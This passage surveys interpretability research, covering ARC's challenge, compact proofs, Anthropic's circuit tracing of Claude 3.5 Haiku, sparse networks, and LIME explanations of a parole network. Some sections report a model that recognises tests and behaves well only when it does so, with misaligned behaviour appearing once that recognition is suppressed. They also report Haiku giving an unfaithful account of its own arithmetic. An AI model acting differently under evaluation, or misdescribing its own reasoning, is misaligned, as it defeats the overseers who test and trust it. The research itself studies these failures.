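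His simplification probably removes what ARC most wants explained, which is how often the network fails. The network gets almost 5% of lists wrong. If it makes no mistakes when the eight smaller numbers are zero, those errors must depend on the eight numbers. A description that uses only the two largest can still show how the network finds the right answer.

### Three standards for full understanding

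Nanda and colleagues aimed for a description that informed readers would find convincing. By this standard, people understand a network if they can state its method, point to the parts that carry out each step, and show by experiment that those parts matter. The network that adds modulo 113 meets the standard. But people may stop looking too soon. A reader who saw circles in the embedding of a pizza network could easily have mistaken it for a clock network, and those who accepted the original account did so even though nobody had described the internal workings of one layer.

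ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as close as one that random sampling would give for the same amount of computing. ARC would consider matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, and has issued the task as a public challenge, although running this network on 1,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy only to within about 0.7 percentage points. A method must do well on average over many slightly altered versions of the network, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

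Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures, which sampling is likely to miss. *Returning to ARC*, a statement by the organisation's executive director, describes the larger aim as finding such explanations for neural networks and using them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

ARC reserves the term "full understanding" for explanations that pass an even harder test, called surprise accounting. An explanation usually relies on facts about the weights that could have been otherwise, and each such yes-or-no fact adds one bit of surprise. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22, for a total of 40. Training must also have selected the weights to some degree, which can be measured in bits too. If the explanation contains no more surprise than this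 selection accounts for, no coincidence remains unexplained. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly about right for this network, though it has no exact figure for the selection.

A third standard is a short proof that the network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this standard on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copy whatever they attend to.

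Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its accuracy without using this description. A shorter proof uses the description to cover many inputs at once, but must assume that everything the description omits lowers accuracy as much as possible.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check three paths through the network separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
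| Use much more of the description | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

A proof is more successful if it gives a higher guarantee for the same work, or the same guarantee for less work. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that the description fitted more closely. A short proof therefore gives a better guarantee when it is based on a faithful explanation, one that describes the computation the network actually performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

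The standard can also settle disputes between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. Earlier researchers had offered conflicting explanations of these networks. The paper turned its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and the proof based on its own explanation gave higher guarantees with less computation.

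A network can count as understood by one of these standards but not by another. The description of the networks that find the largest number would convince most readers, yet a proof based on it guarantees only about 70% accuracy, although the networks are almost always right. The gap of about 30 points comes from small leftover effects that are harmless in practice but for which the proof must assume the worst case. An estimate like ARC's can make milder assumptions about them, and Gross and colleagues suggest moving in that direction. But an estimate can be accurate without helping anyone understand the network. ARC wants an algorithm to produce the estimates eventually, and says its approach may not be "interpretability" at all.

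### When a new description makes a network intelligible

By Zerilli's criterion, the network that adds modulo 113 is only tractable, because its units combine their inputs nonlinearly. Described in terms of frequencies, however, its scores are close to a sum of five waves, which a reader can study one at a time, much as a doctor reads the graphs of the pneumonia model. This description, found by Nanda and colleagues, let people understand parts of the network that had meant nothing to them before, without any change to the weights.

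Multiplication provides a clearer example. Researchers who applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply found nearly every frequency in use, and the networks' method seemed less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 12 − 7 = 5. The paper's one-layer transformer multiplies modulo 113 in this way, turning multiplication into addition on a circle. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of size, a few frequencies stand out and the units fall into clear groups.

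Whether a system is intelligible therefore depends on the descriptions people have found as well as on its type. This fits Humphreys's view that a process can be opaque to someone at one time and clear later. The type still makes a practical difference, because a decision tree comes with a readable description and a network does not. Researchers had to discover the description of the modular addition network, and they already knew the mathematics of the task well.

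A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Researchers worked out the method used by a network with about 227,000 parameters, while several attempts to explain one with 432 have fallen short. However, ARC demands more of an explanation than Nanda and colleagues did. The larger network also had 512 units for a task that takes a few waves, whereas the smaller one has to track ten positions with 16 units, which may force it to use each unit for several purposes. ARC argues that fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand large language models, though researchers disagree about whether that is a sensible goal.

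Some networks may have no better description to find. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless, though the real errors stayed small. They suspect that in many cases there is no short reason, understandable to a human, why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a person could know such a network's main method and still have to run it to find out how well it works.

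## A large language model traced one prompt at a time

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have studied a network far larger than any of ARC's, but they chose a narrower task. They explain only how the network produced one word in reply to one prompt.

The network is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. Nobody programmed the strategies it uses, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post for general readers, that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. Anthropic published two papers on the problem in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies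 it to Haiku.

### A readable substitute for the units

Haiku is a transformer, like the network that adds modulo 113, but has many layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of units processes the information at each position. A typical unit responds to several unrelated things, so we can't understand the network by reading its units one at a time. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

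Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the units. Its components are features. Training penalises it for inaccurate output and also for having many features active at once. For layer ℓ, it computes:

aₗ = J(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, and the weights Eₗ turn it into one number per feature. The function J sets every number below a threshold to zero, and the result, aₗ, is the activity of the layer's features. Each D is a set of weights that turns one layer's feature activity into a contribution to layer ℓ. The total, ŷₗ, is the substitute's estimate of what the original units produce.

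The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it.

The estimates are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also copy from Haiku how much attention each position pays to the others, and hold those amounts fixed. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum over everything that feeds into it:

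input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of source s, and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to t. The formula resembles Ruth's risk score in the pneumonia model, because anyone can see how much each source contributed. But the pneumonia graphs apply to every patient, while this sum describes only one prompt. The attention, error terms and active features change from prompt to prompt.

An attribution graph shows each active feature as a point and each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the points and arrows that have little influence on the output, which cuts the number of points about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles.

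### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes correctly with 95. Addition is easier to test thoroughly than most tasks because researchers can try every sum in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature.

The graph for 36 + 59 shows an exact calculation of the last digit alongside a rough calculation of the total.

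1. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings. It activates features for sums ending in 5.
2. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that pair of sizes. It activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The pair features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Haiku needs something like them for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature, fed directly by the two numbers, were active for every pair that adds up to 5. Its input would be the sum of two amounts, one depending on each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to exceed the feature's threshold, so together they would exceed twice the threshold. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four amounts, so at least one of those pairs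 would also activate the feature, although neither adds up to 5. The pair features avoid this problem by providing an intermediate step.

This account describes the substitute, which might add differently from Haiku. To check, the researchers intervened in Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time, kept the attention fixed, and recorded the effects on the other features and the answer.

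| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | Last-digit features weaken, the rough total barely changes, and Haiku answers 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | Last-digit features weaken, and Haiku answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough total weakens, and last-digit features barely change |
| Endings 6 and 9 as a pair | Likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Likely answers spread over a wider range |

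The experiment supports the claim that Haiku runs two largely separate calculations, since damaging one left the other mostly intact, but the evidence for the details is weaker. The answer 98 would make sense if Haiku had used the ending 9 twice, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

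Haiku's explanation of how it did the sum was post hoc and unfaithful. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had reached 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for 95 contained the same features as before, for the rough total and the table of endings. Haiku had presumably learned from its training text how people explain addition, which is a separate skill from adding.

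Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Lindsey and colleagues cite, describe the same ability differently. They found that language models add partly by the clock method, the rotation that Nanda and colleagues discovered in their small network. The two descriptions are compatible, because a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers also gives the last digit. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

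### From one prompt to others

Haiku uses some of the same parts on other texts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the year Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They could not explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

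Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only ten of the 27 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so even closely matched prompts produced noticeably different explanations.

The method can also contradict what researchers expect. In one poem, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it would find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit", while changing the rhyme features anywhere else had no effect. When the researchers inserted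 features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have chosen its rhyme in advance, or the substitute model may have no feature for the word Haiku had chosen, and the researchers can't tell which. A mechanism missing from a graph may therefore still be present in the network, which is a serious limitation for anyone checking a model for something dangerous.

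### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the problem is that the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly. The researchers also built a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model. Without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly demanding, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's substitute had a normalised error of about 22% in reproducing the output of the model's units, compared with about 12% for the smaller model's substitute.

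Error terms correct for the differences between the substitute and the real model, but nobody can interpret them. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The substitute was probably trained on little text like this. An inspector looking for unusual behaviour would often study unusual text, where the method is likely to be weakest.

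Attention is a bigger omission. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that it chose B because of a feature for text that follows "(B)", but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. That step happened in attention, which the method copies from Haiku without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts where this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

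The graphs also show only active features, although a mistake can happen because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents an answer, it may be because something wrongly suppressed these features, but the graph will not show them. The researchers found them by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. To choose that comparison, they had to know roughly what they were looking for.

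Even a feature that does appear may have the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature from samples of text, and thought it represented any sum ending in 5. After plotting all 10,000 sums, they found that it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every sum, but there is no complete list of the requests a model should refuse. Labels can also be too general. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature for saying that word was active in all twelve.

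A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, not counting the experiments to test that picture. In the 74 hours it takes to see the whole hospital readmission model, a researcher could study only 37 to 74 of Haiku's responses.

### Whether the parts add up to the whole

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook object to explaining AI systems piece by piece. Researchers usually develop many explanation tools and choose one to suit each system, audience and question, a practice Kästner and Crook call divide and conquer. One such tool, LIME, approximates a model's behaviour around a single decision with a linear model to show which inputs mattered most. Other tools show what an applicant would have to change to get a different result. Kästner and Crook accept that these tools are useful, but they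 argue that no number of such results will show how the system works as a whole, and that people need to know this to predict what it will do in new situations.

Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary tests had not led anyone to expect this mistake, and a tool that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers examining the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

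Kästner and Crook's remedy is mechanistic interpretability, pursued the way biologists study an organism. Researchers divide a behaviour into simpler functions, find the parts responsible for each, and test their conclusions by experiment. In the main example, Chris Olah and colleagues found that units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, combine to detect lines and then combine lines into curves. More than 50,000 parameters contribute to detecting curves, but the network's method takes only a few sentences to describe. One of the researchers then set the weights of a similar network by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way.

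The objection to LIME is convincing, but it also partly applies to the remedy. Looking inside a network makes an explanation more faithful, but not necessarily broader. Curve detection is one function in the early layers of a much larger network. Anthropic's researchers used the kinds of experiment that Kästner and Crook recommend, and they still produced one explanation per prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to look beyond single prompts by studying connections between features that are the same for every prompt. This worked for addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that are active on sums. Elsewhere, most of the connections were hard to interpret. With millions of features, many pairs have strong connections that never affect anything because the two features are never active together. Researchers can ignore such pairs, but then they also miss cases where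 one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

Experiments on single parts can also mislead when several parts can produce the same result. If all 100 trees in a forest vote yes, removing any one doesn't change the forest's answer, so someone who tested the trees one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Similarly, when an experimenter disables one part of a language model, others can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the same answer on almost every prompt. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes more directly from Dallas to Austin.

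A mathematician commenting on an online post about interpretability asked whether each small region of inputs might have its own explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Separate explanations need not prevent full understanding. For ARC's ten-parameter network, researchers combined the explanations of its six regions into one. Doing the same for a language model would require finding patterns that hold across a vast number of regions.

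Kästner and Crook answer that such patterns are likely because a network reuses the same structures many times, so nobody needs to examine every parameter. They add that findings about one language model may carry over to others. The feature for the endings 6 and 9 fits the first point, since it serves sums, citations and tables. But a part that serves many purposes takes longer to understand, because someone has to check what it does in each.

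### Networks trained to be readable

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises building an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried something similar with language models. They trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit depends on only a few others. The group of parts behind a behaviour, which researchers call a circuit, can then be small enough to follow.

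Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares the results with a well-known 2022 study that traced a simple behaviour in an ordinary language model to more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and the study did not explain the blocks of units. In the sparse networks, about half a dozen channels and units are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand such a circuit fully with a day's work. To check that nothing else was needed, the researchers replaced the activity of every part outside the circuit with its average over ordinary training text.

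Gao acknowledges that stricter tests exist, and that units picked at random from a sparse network are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the researchers isolated. The networks are also new, so the results don't directly explain any model already in use. He thinks researchers could extend the technique to existing models, perhaps one narrow behaviour at a time, but he accepts that it can't by itself scale to the most capable ones. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

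### Full understanding or useful findings

Researchers disagree about whether to keep full understanding as the goal. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the immediate obstacle and described what he hoped would become possible once researchers overcame it. Gao defends the goal with two main arguments. First, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims may be hard to distinguish by its behaviour from one that is only pretending to. He compares studying behaviour alone to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Second, future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety technique works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

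He also claims that researchers can measure their progress without defining full understanding exactly. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. The zero scores leave plenty of room for progress, but they also show that full understanding is far away.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the opposing case. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge each method by its performance on a measurable task.

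Its leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The field had spent years on sparse autoencoders, an older relative of the transcoder, but this simple method did at least as well as directions found with them.

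The example shows that partial understanding can be useful, since it exposed a misleading test result, but it doesn't show that partial understanding is enough. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. Google DeepMind also says that a core difficulty is confirming that such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. If it is one, the true rate could be lower. Knowing how the model recognises tests would help settle the question, which is Gao's point.

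Google DeepMind's reasons for doubting the ambitious goal are mostly practical. Self-repair makes experiments hard to interpret, and the errors in substitutes like Anthropic's show no sign of disappearing. Current models also act over many steps and use other software, so an explanation of one token covers very little of what they do. Sparse networks show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable models. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours* in 2025, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its own statement, writing that ambitious work might succeed with more time and should continue as one of several approaches.

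Judging methods by their performance on tasks also has risks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach "quietly broken". Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that scores well on a test by detecting a model's explicit statements that it should lie, but misses any deception the model doesn't spell out.

### Whether full understanding is possible at all

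Nobody could fathom a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, by working through its arithmetic. People can fully understand such a model only if it has a much shorter description that is still accurate. Those who think full understanding is impossible may mean that no such description exists, or that people will never find and check one.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system can have no explanation, even in principle, that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all the facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant, and naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

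The heart-disease forest shows that this doesn't follow. Two of Omar's four facts guarantee his prediction, so an explanation that mentions only those two is short and completely accurate. Some decisions may have no such short explanation, but we can't tell that from the number of inputs.

His more general argument relies on the fact that some strings of binary digits cannot be compressed. There are eight strings of three digits, such as 010, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length. Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model and its data, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

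The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, and a trained network is not a random string. Five waves describe the network that adds modulo 113, but they don't reproduce its scores exactly. The remainder may have no short description, and if "completely accurate" includes every decimal place of every score, Yampolskiy could be right even about this network. But the five waves are enough to explain how it gets its answers. An explanation has to be accurate only about what the person asked, which is usually much less than everything the network computes.

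Yampolskiy also argues that some ideas would be too difficult for any human. He suggests that these include anything that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how hard an idea is. People working together and with tools can also understand things that none of them could understand alone. The proof of the four-colour theorem is a better example for his case, because nobody can take in the whole proof and a superintelligent system might often give reasons of that kind.

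Other critics raise practical objections. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that a short program can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights, so the program is far easier to understand than the trained network. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Both arguments are persuasive for language models, which store an enormous number of facts. A complete description of Haiku would have to include the capital of Texas and everything else the model has learned.

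But someone can understand the training program without understanding the network. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task with nearly the same design, and some learned the clock method while others learned the pizza method. A person can also understand how an encyclopedia works without memorising it, by knowing how to look things up. If full understanding only requires that someone could answer any question about the model, given enough time, then how much knowledge the model stores is not a decisive objection.

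A reply to Gao's post argues that even this weaker goal can't be achieved. To be certain of an answer about one part of a model, a person must rule out that some structure elsewhere changes it, which requires knowing the whole model. Self-repair and parts that work against the expected result make it hard to reach even a well-supported answer. Haiku, for instance, has a feature that makes "Austin" less likely exactly when "Austin" is the probable next word, and Lindsey and colleagues aren't sure why.

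This is the most persuasive of the arguments, although it doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. In the pneumonia model, a doctor can be sure that asthma affects a patient's score only through the graphs that include it, because the formula allows no other route. The same assurance about a language model would require explaining its attention and removing the error terms, which nobody has yet done for Haiku, even for one word of its output.

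## A parole-risk network explained by its reasons

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of one of Haiku's responses, and a prisoner who has just lost a parole hearing could do little with the result. Zerilli thinks the prisoner rarely needs such an analysis. He argues that people usually need only the reasons for a decision to judge whether it was justified, in the form officials use when they give reasons to one another. He thinks this is true even of networks that are merely tractable.

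His example is a network that Turgut Ozkan described in a 2017 dissertation on predicting reoffending. It takes 80 input variables, such as age, sex, type of offence and number of prior arrests, and passes them through three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and a single unit gives the score, the network has 80 × 10 + 10 × 40 + 40 × 4 + 4 = 1,364 weights. At one multiplication a second, a person could compute a prisoner's score in about 23 minutes, which is arguably a reasonable time, so the network comes close to passing half of the test for being fathomable. But the person would not know why the score was high, and ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network a third of this size.

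### Beliefs and a goal

Zerilli borrows his method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the thing's material. In the design stance, we work from what the parts are for, as a mechanic does with a diagram of a chainsaw. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An observer who assumes that it "wants" to win, and "knows" the rules and the position, can rank the 20 or 30 possible moves and expect one of the best few. Calculating the flow of electrons would give a more exact prediction but take an absurd amount of work.

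Zerilli does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. On his account, something plays the role of a belief if attributing it to the system makes the system easier to predict. The parole network then has beliefs of two kinds: the 80 facts about a prisoner, and the generalisations it acquired in training, which exist only as patterns in its weights. He suggests, very crudely, that the generalisations might include these:

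- Prisoners above a certain age whose offence exceeds a certain seriousness are high-risk, and others are low-risk.
- Prisoners with more than a certain number of recorded episodes are high-risk, and others are low-risk.
- Prisoners who have behaved well are low-risk, and others are high-risk.

Zerilli sets the age at 21 and the seriousness at 8 on a scale of 10. A well-behaved first offender of 18 with a category 7 offence is then easy to predict as low-risk, because all three rules agree. Victor, an invented prisoner of 30, has behaved well since committing a category 9 offence. The first rule makes him high-risk and the third makes him low-risk, and the list doesn't show which rule takes precedence. Zerilli acknowledges in a footnote that such beliefs may hold only for particular decisions and may contradict the system's more general ones. Victor would therefore have the difficult task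 of finding out which of them decided his own score.

Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid to show that a few beliefs can be enough. He reads them as finding that age and previous convictions predict the output of a tool with 137 variables, evidently COMPAS. But their actual result was that a model with two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. Two methods can each be right 65% of the time and still disagree on up to 70% of defendants, so equal accuracy doesn't show that anyone can predict one method's output from the other's.

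The network's goal is to give each prisoner a score that matches the risk of reoffending. Zerilli concedes that this goal is trivial compared with winning at chess, but he thinks it still matters. A parole officer who believes a prisoner is dangerous might release him anyway because of a private connection, so the officer's beliefs alone don't determine the decision. The network has no private interests, and Zerilli thinks people can safely assume that it acts on its generalisations.

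### Why reasons might be enough

Parole board members can't list the operations of their brains, and nobody expects them to. Zerilli argues that if a network takes over an official's job, the kind of explanation people accept from the official should normally be enough for the network. He treats this as a presumption that special features of a system can override.

One such feature is that people can test networks far more thoroughly than they can test officials. Anyone who can query the network can give it the same case thousands of times, changing one fact each time, whereas an official would remember the first hearing. Zerilli asks only that explanations of a network predict its decisions as well as officials' explanations predict theirs, and he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well officials' explanations do this. It isn't clear why Victor should settle for such a vague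 standard when better evidence is available.

Zerilli has two further arguments that don't depend on the comparison with people. The first is that a short explanation is more useful. A council that bans tall buildings could publish scans of its members' brains from the days before the vote, but residents learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities. Similarly, Victor would struggle to find what he needs to know in a list of 1,364 weights.

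The other argument is that predictions can test an explanation. If Victor's prior arrests explain his score, fewer arrests should have lowered it, and prisoners with similar records should get similar scores. Zerilli wants an explanation to predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, including those for new inputs. He does not think prediction alone is enough, because someone could predict every score by running a copy of the network and still not understand any of them.

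To judge an explanation that passes both tests, people still need to know what counts as a good reason in the field. Suppose a prisoner learns that the network links his Hispanic heritage and his sibling's conviction for union picketing to a high risk of crime. Zerilli says these links are enough to challenge the score's legality, and he is surely right that knowing the network's weights would add little. But they are enough only because the reasons are bad. Showing that a score is justified is harder, because a respectable reason justifies it only if no worse reason also contributed, and a short explanation leaves out most of the contributions.

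Zerilli accepts that engineers need a deeper explanation to repair or improve a system, and that everyone needs one if the short explanation predicts badly. He also expects deeper explanations of very simple systems, because what they do hardly amounts to making a decision. Awkwardly, this means a parole service could reduce its duty to explain by replacing a three-rule list with a network.

Zerilli's remaining exception is a correlation that nobody can make sense of. Knowledge of the circumstances sometimes explains it, as it did for asthma and pneumonia. If it doesn't, a reviewer may be unable to say whether the decision was justified, even with a rich account of the system. Zerilli still thinks it would be rash to dismiss the correlation merely because it is surprising. The reviewer in such a case lacks knowledge about prisoners, which a deeper look into the network is unlikely to provide.

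### How LIME finds a reason

Zerilli thinks that researchers already have tools for finding a network's learned generalisations. His main example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application.
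2. It runs the original system on every copy and records the answers, which requires only black-box access.
3. It fits a linear model to those answers, and gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It reports the inputs that matter most in the linear model.

Suppose that a very simple network computes a risk score by multiplying the number of prior arrests, a, by the seriousness of the offence, s, and that a score of 30 or more counts as high risk. Victor has two prior arrests and a category 9 offence, so he scores 18. If LIME spreads its altered copies evenly around his case, the best linear fit is:

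score ≈ 9a + 2s − 18

Near Victor's case, one more arrest adds 9 points and one more category of seriousness adds 2, so LIME reports his arrests as the main reason. For a prisoner with three arrests and a category 10 offence, LIME's formula gives 29 and the network gives 30, and these scores fall on opposite sides of the line. For a prisoner with eight arrests and a category 2 offence, the formula gives 58 and the network gives 16. A new fit around that prisoner would make seriousness the main reason, at 8 points a category against 2 points an arrest. Each explanation is right about the prisoner it was fitted to, but neither describes the network as a whole.

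The best-known use of LIME involved a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. In the training photographs, the wolves generally had snow behind them and the huskies did not, and LIME showed that the network relied on the snow. Zerilli restates this finding as reasoning in which the network believes that snow indicates a wolf and that this picture contains snow, and so concludes that the animal is a wolf. Anyone can reject that reasoning without knowing any of the network's weights. Zerilli sees the same structure in explanations by example, such as one that explains a cancer diagnosis by showing similar tumours from the training data.

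He admits that local methods do badly when many inputs contribute about equally. An explanation then has to name too many inputs to be short if it is to predict well. The parole network has 80 input variables, so it could easily produce such cases.

### Reasons that predict well and are still wrong

Rudin objects that imitations of black boxes are sometimes wrong about the original, and the people affected can't tell when. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding", because the reasons a post hoc method produces need not be the actual ones. In Fleisher's statement of the objection, a post hoc explanation computes a different function from the original system and sometimes makes different predictions. An explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding, so post hoc explanations give none.

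Fleisher admits both faults but denies that they matter so much, since scientists learn from models that have them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No real gas is like that, but the law is roughly accurate in many conditions, and learning it helps students understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. These false assumptions remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

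LIME simplifies in a similar way, according to Fleisher. It greys out the background of a cat picture to show that the background made no important difference. Its limit to small changes also suits loan applicants, because they can more easily raise their income a little than change their whole financial history.

This answers the claim that an inaccurate model can never explain anything, but a particular LIME explanation may still be bad. Physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas critics of LIME complain, as Zerilli notes, that it is unclear how large a region around a case the explanation should cover. Mittelstadt and colleagues also noticed that such methods resemble scientific models, and took this as a reason to doubt that most of them give understanding.

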